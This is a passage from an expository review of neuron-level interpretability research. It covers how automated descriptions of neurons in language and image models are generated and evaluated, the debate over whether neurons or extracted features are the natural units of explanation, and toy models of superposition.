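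A neuron can also respond to different things at different strengths. Neuron 136 in one of ResNet-50's late layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations are mostly on animals that look like dogs. Oikarinen and Weng describe such neurons with a weighted sum of concepts, which for this one begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The predicted activation on a photograph is the sum of each weight times the probability that the photograph shows that concept. They fit the weights to the whole range of activations and allow up to ten concepts per neuron.

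### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also allows a neuron in a language model to have more than one description. One language model writes a long, inclusive account of the neuron's strongest activations, and another splits it into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering program groups conditions that mean nearly the same thing. For each group, a language model then rewrites a representative description up to five times, guided by the simulation scores of its earlier attempts.

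On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, this produced an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, and the rewriting contributed about 0.05 to 0.10 of that. Liu and colleagues report scores only for their own method, with and without the rewriting, and compare it with other methods through side-by-side examples of descriptions. They studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most.

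One of their examples raises doubts about the number of meanings. Transluce's method describes neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to certain American towns, often with universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three descriptions, which cover the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Since Rolla is a town and towns are populated places, these look more like three guesses at one meaning than three meanings. The last is also too broad if the neuron doesn't respond to most of the world's cities. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on how the language models word the descriptions.

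### Descriptions from the weights

Another way to avoid relying on a few extreme passages is to start from the neuron's weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token. The result is also a score for every token. If the vector carries a single concept, a small set of related tokens should score very high and the rest should score near zero.

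They measure this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, measured in standard deviations. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If ten of 10,000 tokens scored 20 and the rest followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis would be over 80. Neurons that other researchers had already found to carry one clear concept tend to have a high kurtosis. In two models, the typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than at least 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

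Most neurons are less tidy, so Avrahamy and colleagues search for simple directions in the weights. Their program, ROTATE, turns the weight vector to raise its kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original. They call the result a vocabulary channel. The program then hides the tokens that stand out in this channel and starts again, up to 50 times per vector. This search needs no text. To describe a channel in words, however, they show a language model both the channel's top tokens and the passages that activate it, so the final descriptions depend on data.

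They tested each channel by having a language model write 40 texts that fit its description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the fitting texts. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% for sparse autoencoder features and 17% to 25% for random descriptions. Even in the best layer, more than a quarter of the channels failed, although the test only requires a difference in averages.

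Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into one description for each pole and compared these with Transluce's descriptions on 150 Llama neurons. A language model read a passage that activated the neuron and judged which description explained it better. The descriptions made from channels had their greatest advantage on passages ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. This fits the finding that Transluce's method covers only the top of the activation range. The comparisons do not show that either description was good, because the judge only picked the better one.

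### Texts that fit the description but do not activate the neuron

A simulation score can be high even when the description is far too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the predictions for them are right. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although one of the two years it names does not activate the neuron.

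Huang and colleagues therefore looked for such errors directly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI descriptions with scores of at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of what each one described, such as different days of the week. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron and checked whether its description covered them. Of the examples that fitted a description, 64% activated the neuron (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on Wednesday in one sentence but not on Thursday in another. The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero as firing. But among these 300 neurons, OpenAI's scores had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well the descriptions did on it.

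Some of the descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" might cover every Italian dish or only the ingredients of a pizza. Other descriptions name a general class and then a narrower one, such as punctuation that ends a sentence, "specifically periods". It is unclear whether such a neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language, because its expressions have definite meanings.

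Human judges can miss that a description is too broad if they see only the neuron's strongest activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies with human raters show them a neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall. If a neuron fires only on dogs, the description "animals" fits all its top images, and the raters never learn that the neuron doesn't fire on cats. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues propose correlating the neuron's activations with the presence of the concept across all images in a collection.

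This is difficult with people, because most concepts are rare and raters make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater going through all 1,000 would probably mark the lizard, but would also mark about 130 other images by mistake. Rating every image would also cost about $600 for each description. The researchers used an image-recognition model to help select the images that matter most to the correlation, showed raters mostly those, and corrected for this selection in the calculation. They also combined several ratings of each image, accounting for the error rate and the concept's rarity. Together, these changes made the evaluation about 150 times cheaper.

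The researchers used this test to compare popular ways of describing neurons in two image networks. Oikarinen and Weng's method, which fits the whole range of activations, gave the best descriptions. It did better than recent methods in which a language model writes the description, usually from the images that activate the neuron most. Two of the researchers had developed the best-performing method, but the result agrees with what Avrahamy and colleagues found in Llama.

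### What makes a neuron fire and what it does to the output

Almost all of these tests check what makes a neuron activate, so a description can pass them without explaining how the neuron affects what the model writes. For example, OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the model nevertheless uses the neurons for the concepts in OpenAI's descriptions. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers then replace the activation of a neuron described as responding to years with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now output 2001. They ran similar experiments for numbers, verbs, times and places, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into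 the past tense.

They never found a task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. So they changed larger and larger shares of the neurons together, starting with those whose descriptions best fitted the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. The exception was numbers, where the descriptions helped somewhat. Ignoring the descriptions and choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words but not on others worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

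Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects. But the neurons chosen by their activity succeeded, which suggests that the descriptions are partly at fault. The model had neurons that carried these concepts, and OpenAI's descriptions did not identify them. OpenAI also never claimed that its method covered effects, so the experiment shows a limit on what people can do with these descriptions more than it refutes them.

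A description of a neuron's effects has to start from its output vector. Avrahamy and colleagues divide this vector into channels in the same way as the input weights. To test the channels, they removed one at a time, inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to put it into words, and counted how often each channel's words appeared. Removing a channel made its words appear 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more common on average, perhaps because they had less competition. This is good evidence about what the output vector contains, but it doesn't show how much the neuron changes the model's ordinary writing, where thousands of other neurons add their own vectors.

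Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that grade descriptions by simulation, and only three that change the activations of the described part and look at the output.

### Images made from descriptions of monkey neurons

A more encouraging result comes from neuroscience. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, then used the descriptions to make new images. Neurons in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, respond to simple patterns such as edges at a certain angle, while neurons in V4, further along, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

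An earlier study by Franke and others recorded these neurons while monkeys looked at pictures. Artificial networks called digital twins, trained on these recordings, predict how each neuron would respond to any image. Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. A language model captioned those 15 and described what the captions had in common. For one V4 neuron, this was a prominent, high-contrast shape resembling an eye. An image generator then produced new pictures from the description, and a program shifted, turned and resized them to suit the neuron. The twin then predicted the neuron's response to the adjusted pictures.

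For 96.1% of the 205 V4 neurons, the best of these pictures had a predicted response in the top 5% of responses to natural photographs. Random photographs, shifted and resized in the same way, reached this level for only 8.8% of neurons. Descriptions of what suppresses a V4 neuron worked equally well, giving predicted responses in the bottom 5% for 97.6% of the neurons tested. In V1, they did so for only 56.6%. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because everyday language is poor at specifying exact angles and spacings.

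These pictures are a stronger test than passages that a neuron has already responded to, because a wrong description should produce pictures that the neuron doesn't respond to. But the study counts only the best picture for each neuron, and the neuron might respond just as strongly to something the description omits. The study therefore tests precision more than recall, in Huang and colleagues' terms. It also changes the neuron's input but not the neuron itself, so it doesn't show what the neuron does for the rest of the brain.

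No monkey has yet seen the generated pictures. In the V4 twin, each "neuron" is a weighted sum of units in a version of ResNet-50, so the study tested descriptions of an artificial network that imitates a monkey's brain. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 52% of those recorded in V4. They also note that the twin, the captioning model and the image generator all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs could agree for that reason. But the random photographs went through the same twin, so similar training data cannot explain the whole difference.

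### What a correct sentence leaves out

Better methods may eventually provide a correct sentence about what activates each neuron and another about its effects, but these sentences would still lack exact values. Suppose three neurons affect the score of the word "loan". Two raise it, by 2 and by 3, and the third lowers it by 4.9, so together they raise it by 0.1. If the third neuron's activation were 10% higher, they would instead lower the score by about 0.4. The neurons' descriptions would be the same in both cases. Their simulation scores would also be the same if the third neuron were always 10% more active, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A weighted sum of concepts does give a number, but only a rough estimate.

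The descriptions would also not explain how the neurons combine. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what the parts of a model represent, not how the model computes one part from another. When they built a tool for searching the descriptions, they found that there were still too many descriptions to use directly. The tool first has to group the neurons that bear on a question, and it sometimes misses the informative groups.

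Grouping neurons by their descriptions can also miss information that many neurons carry weakly. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations of 16 neurons in one layer. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept. The score was 0.69 with 16 random neurons, whose descriptions usually had nothing to do with the concept.

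## The view that neurons are the natural units of explanation

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He changed his mind after many months of studying neurons at the startup Goodfire, and explained why in an October 2026 essay. He argues that researchers can study a network directly by looking at its neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and running experiments to test explanations. The alternative is to train a second network to extract features and then study those, usually ignoring the original network. He thinks the field settled on this alternative because researchers, including himself, misread a few early examples.

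Those examples come from Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed spending thousands of hours tracing its neurons and their connections, and found the network surprisingly approachable. They could see how it builds a circle detector from curves, and a dog head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that these became a roadblock for the project. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

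### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous of the confusing neurons is neuron 55 in layer 4e. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Researchers explained this by superposition. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so a network with too few neurons could use one neuron for both with little harm.

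Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, traces the earlier mistake to feature visualisation, which researchers used to rely on. In this method, a program adjusts an artificial image until a neuron's activation is as high as possible, but it can do so along paths that real photographs don't use. Inception v1 was trained on many images of cats and dogs, so bits of whisker and fur appeared in the artificial images and made people think of animals. Cammarata changed the program so that its images had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs. He also looked at the neuron's other pole, the images that suppress it most.

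These methods showed that the neuron responded to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The new cases are better evidence than the cats and cars. People can nearly always think of something two objects have in common, but nobody who believed in a "cat or car" neuron would have expected it to fire on a jet of water.

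If the neuron does detect V shapes, its activation alone doesn't distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a car. Later neurons have to combine it with other evidence, such as fur or headlights. The new description of the neuron is simpler, but explaining how the network recognises a cat now also requires describing the connections between neurons.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019. *Zoom In* presented it as an example of superposition, because a neuron for cars seemed to feed into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, he used AI agents to trace the signals and ablate connections, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect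 whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. These neurons feed into circuits for both cars and dogs, so their input from the car neuron is an ordinary step in recognising a car from the front.

Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. That is a good reason to stop citing it as proof of superposition in Inception v1. Superposition may still occur in other networks, since the case for it also rests on theory and on experiments with small models.

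### Retraining the network

Two corrected examples are weak evidence about the rest of Inception v1, and its last layer really was hard to interpret. Leiphone reports that researchers could understand about 5% of the neurons there. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. To test this, he retrained the network with newer techniques that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret, and calls this the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

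He then trained versions of it that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had many neurons that each responded to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

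Leiphone describes a more extreme experiment on an earlier layer, 3b, whose signals have no other route through the network. Cammarata cut its 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were interpretable. One, for curves and rings, replaced about ten neurons in the original network that had each detected curves at a different angle, and two others covered various kinds of circle. With fewer neurons, the network seems to have lost fine distinctions. We would expect this if a neuron groups similar things together. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of neurons makes networks combine whatever features don't interfere with each other.

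The retrained network shows that a layer can become readable without anyone extracting features from it. It is weaker evidence about the original Inception v1 or networks built for other purposes. Cammarata replies that he also retrained the original architecture, followed the least legible neurons, and saw their responses spread to related things that made sense. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders split some of Inception v1's polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found the reverse, with extracted features responding several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings can be true, because the paper's result concerns only some neurons.

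### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things with no visible connection. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives an example with images, in which a neuron first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs standing in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

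A finished neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself", or to rapeseed and broccoli, would look polysemantic on either theory. The theories differ on how it acquired the second meaning. Under superposition, the network could have grouped its features in many other ways that would have worked almost as well, so a researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. If neurons develop in small steps, a neuron's meanings share a history, and a researcher who knows one has some idea where to look for the rest.

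This idea has a weakness, which is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. A cat resembles a fox, a fox's face is pointed, and so is the bonnet of a sports car. If researchers could make up such chains afterwards, recursive generalization would fit every neuron and predict nothing. The evidence has to come from watching the steps happen in the right order during training. Cammarata worked on the 2021 paper in which the idea first appeared, and he says he had not yet watched neurons grow over training at that point. He says this is easier now, and that the idea has held up everywhere he has looked.

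Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is representing home repairs and sees that the "iy" neuron is active. The history explains why the neuron covers both meanings, but in practice the researcher still has to find out which one applies to this text.

### What counts as one job

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, by contrast, the OpenAI project counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored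 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The improvement is partly due to better tools and newer models, but the standard has changed too. Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It has one topic if a researcher counts only strong activations, but if weak ones count too, the number depends on whether "the Titanic, sea voyages and steam engines" is one topic or three. A researcher could likewise count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two.

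Errors can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. The tool that Cammarata used for the audit classified some of the Titanic neuron's activations as a separate, unrelated function. In fact, the neuron was often firing just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. In the small samples he has examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, again considering only strong activations.

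Cammarata would rather not reduce the question to a single score, but says he kept one because early readers felt lost without it. He cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many there are. That is reasonable, but the number also matters, because anyone using the neurons needs to know how often a short description will mislead them. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" leaves room for many exceptions. Even the unexplained remainder is large in absolute terms. If 2% to 4% of the poles in Llama-3.1-8B were equally unclear, that would be 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

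### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

In November 2026 Goodfire published the technical companion to the essay, by Tigges, Cammarata and three colleagues. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. They set out three ways neurons could have been poor units of explanation. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, so that only clusters of neurons or directions would make sense. Each neuron might take extreme values on too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

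To decide what counts as one thing, they trace which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's firings and which later neurons used it. They then cluster the firings that have similar circuits and call each cluster a mode. For example, the invented "bank" neuron from the start fires positively near rivers. Texts about kayaking and about flood damage have different topics, but if the same earlier neurons detect the river and the same later ones determine the verb, its firings on both texts belong to one mode.

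Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One exception is a neuron whose main mode is for Colorado but which also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and say that these have a small number of modes which their methods can tell apart. A claim about modes is more precise than a claim that a neuron has "one main job", because it refers to causes and effects inside the network. It still requires deciding how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

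They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the first test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Even at that accuracy, most of its positive predictions could be wrong, because neurons fire strongly on few passages. If a neuron fires on 20 passages out of 10,000, and the judge is 95% accurate on both firing and non-firing passages, it would find 19 of the 20 but also wrongly pick about 500 others. Fewer than 4% of its positive predictions would be correct. Random text is also an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the description, so descriptions that are too broad, like many of those Huang and colleagues examined, could still pass.

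The second test is harder. A model simulated the neuron's activation on each token from its description, and the researchers put the simulated values into the network in place of the real ones. They measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this repaired, as a share of the most that could be repaired:

share recovered = (damage when ablated − damage with simulated values) / (largest repairable damage)

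If ablating a neuron did 100 units of damage, 80 of them repairable, the average result of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired about 58 units. Unlike the simulation scores of 2023, this measure depends on the size of the simulated activations and on whether the errors affect the model's output. The result applies where the neuron is highly active, which is also where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence. In a third test, a model used descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

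These results would not favour neurons in particular if an arbitrary direction in the network's activations did as well, so Tigges and colleagues include baselines made from random directions. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are natural units, its firings should belong to more circuits and be harder to describe. Comparing neurons only with features from a sparse autoencoder would not settle this, because a poor autoencoder could make the neurons look good.

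### Reading what a neuron adds

Researchers outside Goodfire have also supported this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, addresses the three observations that led researchers away from neurons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The paper examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

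They read a neuron's output vector with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who designed it to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement in simple steps. Nudge the residual stream slightly at one layer while the model reads a text, and record how the final layer's vector changes. Averaged over many texts and positions, these responses form a matrix J, which gives the layer's typical influence on the final vector. Multiplying by the matrix U that turns the final vector into token scores shows which words the nudge favours. For a neuron with output vector w, the readout is:

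token scores = U × J × w

Avrahamy and colleagues used a simpler method that leaves out J and multiplies the neuron's weights directly by U, as if the neuron wrote straight to the output. The J-lens accounts for what later layers usually do with the vector, which should matter most for neurons in early layers.

J is an average, so one extreme reading can distort it. Suppose a vector raises the score of "John" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three contexts, but the reading in a fourth is −7. The average is −1, and the lens would wrongly show that the vector lowers the score of "John". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions does corrupt the average. Their improved version, J++, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. Neither version shows what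 a neuron does in a particular text, where later layers may process its output in an unusual way.

Shone and Dunlap illustrate the approach with neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, and Choi and colleagues' description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John". Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it promotes the name by subtracting its output vector. The neuron therefore looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron when judged by the topics of its inputs, even though its output does one thing.

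Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is not comparable with Cammarata's 90%, which is based on counting poles and on what the neuron responds to. The count also depends on the method. The John neuron makes a single contribution, but different earlier neurons probably drive it for passwords and for the Bible, so a method that groups firings by circuit might find two modes. A neuron with a clear output can also be hard to predict, since someone who knows that it adds "John" would not know from that which Johns activate it.

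On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If the John neuron's output promotes "John" at layer 28, it should do much the same several layers earlier or later. This makes describing every neuron more useful, because a reader can compare neurons from different layers without having to interpret each layer's outputs differently.

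They concede more to the third objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are distributed. This fits the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which changing a single neuron never had the expected effect. But the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A model might reach "Paris" through neurons for France, capitals and French words. A researcher could read each of these neurons and follow how the model recalls the fact, but could not point to the place where the model stores it, because no single neuron is essential. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on practical safety tasks.

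Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect such results. She thinks that well-trained models working near their full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the overlap saved, and that the residual stream needs compression far more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a vector of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, the evidence for superposition in the residual stream is compatible with the evidence for clean neurons. Her argument rests partly on toy models, and she presents it as her current belief.

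### Objections and replies

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, while others were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fair at the time, since Cammarata himself calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and its figures for language models came from preliminary audits. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues supplied methods and measurements, and Shone and Dunlap followed with different tests on a different model. Potts's second criticism is stronger, because neither paper shows how to get from readable neurons to an explanation of a whole model.

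Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron needs a recognisable main job to count towards Cammarata's figure. ARC's standard for full understanding is far stricter, and ARC has not yet met it even for its network with 432 parameters. The two figures could both be right if most neurons are easy to label but the labels account for very little of the computation.

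Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Earlier results make it less surprising. In January 2026, for example, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features.

A more specific worry is that describing a neuron's strong activations may miss the effects of its weak ones. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, and that they can remove most of the weaker ones with only modest damage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this measurement to 23 models. If most of the influence does come from these extremes, a description of the strong activations covers most of what matters. But Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50,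 most of a neuron's effect comes from outside its strongest activations. The results may differ because of the kind of network or the way each team measured effects. Until somebody applies both measures to the same model, descriptions that cover only strong activations are safer for language models like the one Tigges and colleagues tested than for neural networks in general.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives direct evidence against treating neurons as the natural units. It compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were worse at reflecting what the network does and made less sense to people. Cammarata could plausibly reply that AlexNet is even older than Inception v1, and that his claim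 is about architectures that let deep layers learn properly. But that would limit the claim to networks with the right design, and researchers would have to check whether it holds for each new architecture.

That matters because the models people most want to understand are not public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' models, though at least some of it probably does. testingthewaters also recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate for nearly everything a neuron normally does and still omit a rare mode, like the one for tornadoes, that matters in an untested situation.

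Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The John neuron is one case where they may matter, because its output alone doesn't distinguish the password cracker from the evangelist. If the model represents which John a text refers to, that information must be somewhere else, perhaps in a pattern across many neurons that can't be found by describing any single one.

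## The view that features must be extracted from the neurons

If a network stores something as a pattern across many neurons, describing each neuron separately may miss it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. When they collected the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, Arabic script appeared only once across all 512 neurons. But they found a direction in the activations, with sizeable contributions from 27 neurons, that responds mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. When they removed the direction, the model became worse at predicting Arabic letters.

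Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere concluded that they should look for such features first. Their main theoretical reason was superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

It seems impossible to store three independent quantities in two numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can do something close to this if the quantities are usually zero. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover x:

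h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, which we can set to zero here.

Suppose there are three features, each either 0 or 1, and h has two numbers. The network can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If several features are active, h is the sum of their directions. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. An active feature adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the other two. These unwanted contributions are called interference, and the ReLU removes them if the total is negative:

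| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network makes no errors when only one feature is active, but it does when two or three are active together. It could instead give two features a number each and ignore the third, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, ignoring one gives an average squared error of 0.01 per input. Features coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the average error with the 120° arrangement is about 0.00015. If each feature is active half the time, however, the 120° arrangement has an average error of 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from ignoring a feature.

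Without the ReLU, the readings of −0.5 would remain as errors even when only one feature was active, and ignoring the third feature would always be better.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks they trained. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have far more dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so two features can interfere much less than in this example. Many features of language are also rare, since most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person or topic. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which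 of their results apply to real networks.

### What clean and mixed neurons show

The small example also shows why finding clean neurons does not rule out superposition. Suppose the two numbers in h were the activations of two neurons. The first neuron would be positive only when the first feature was active, but either of the other two features could make it negative. The second neuron would be positive only when the second feature was active, and negative only when the third was. Three of the four neuron poles would therefore have a simple, correct description, even though the layer stores more features than it has neurons. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the poles in a language model have one main job is therefore compatible with superposition. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, some networks also gave each of the most important features its own dimension, while less important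 features shared dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. A network could store two features in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes by 45° would separate them completely.

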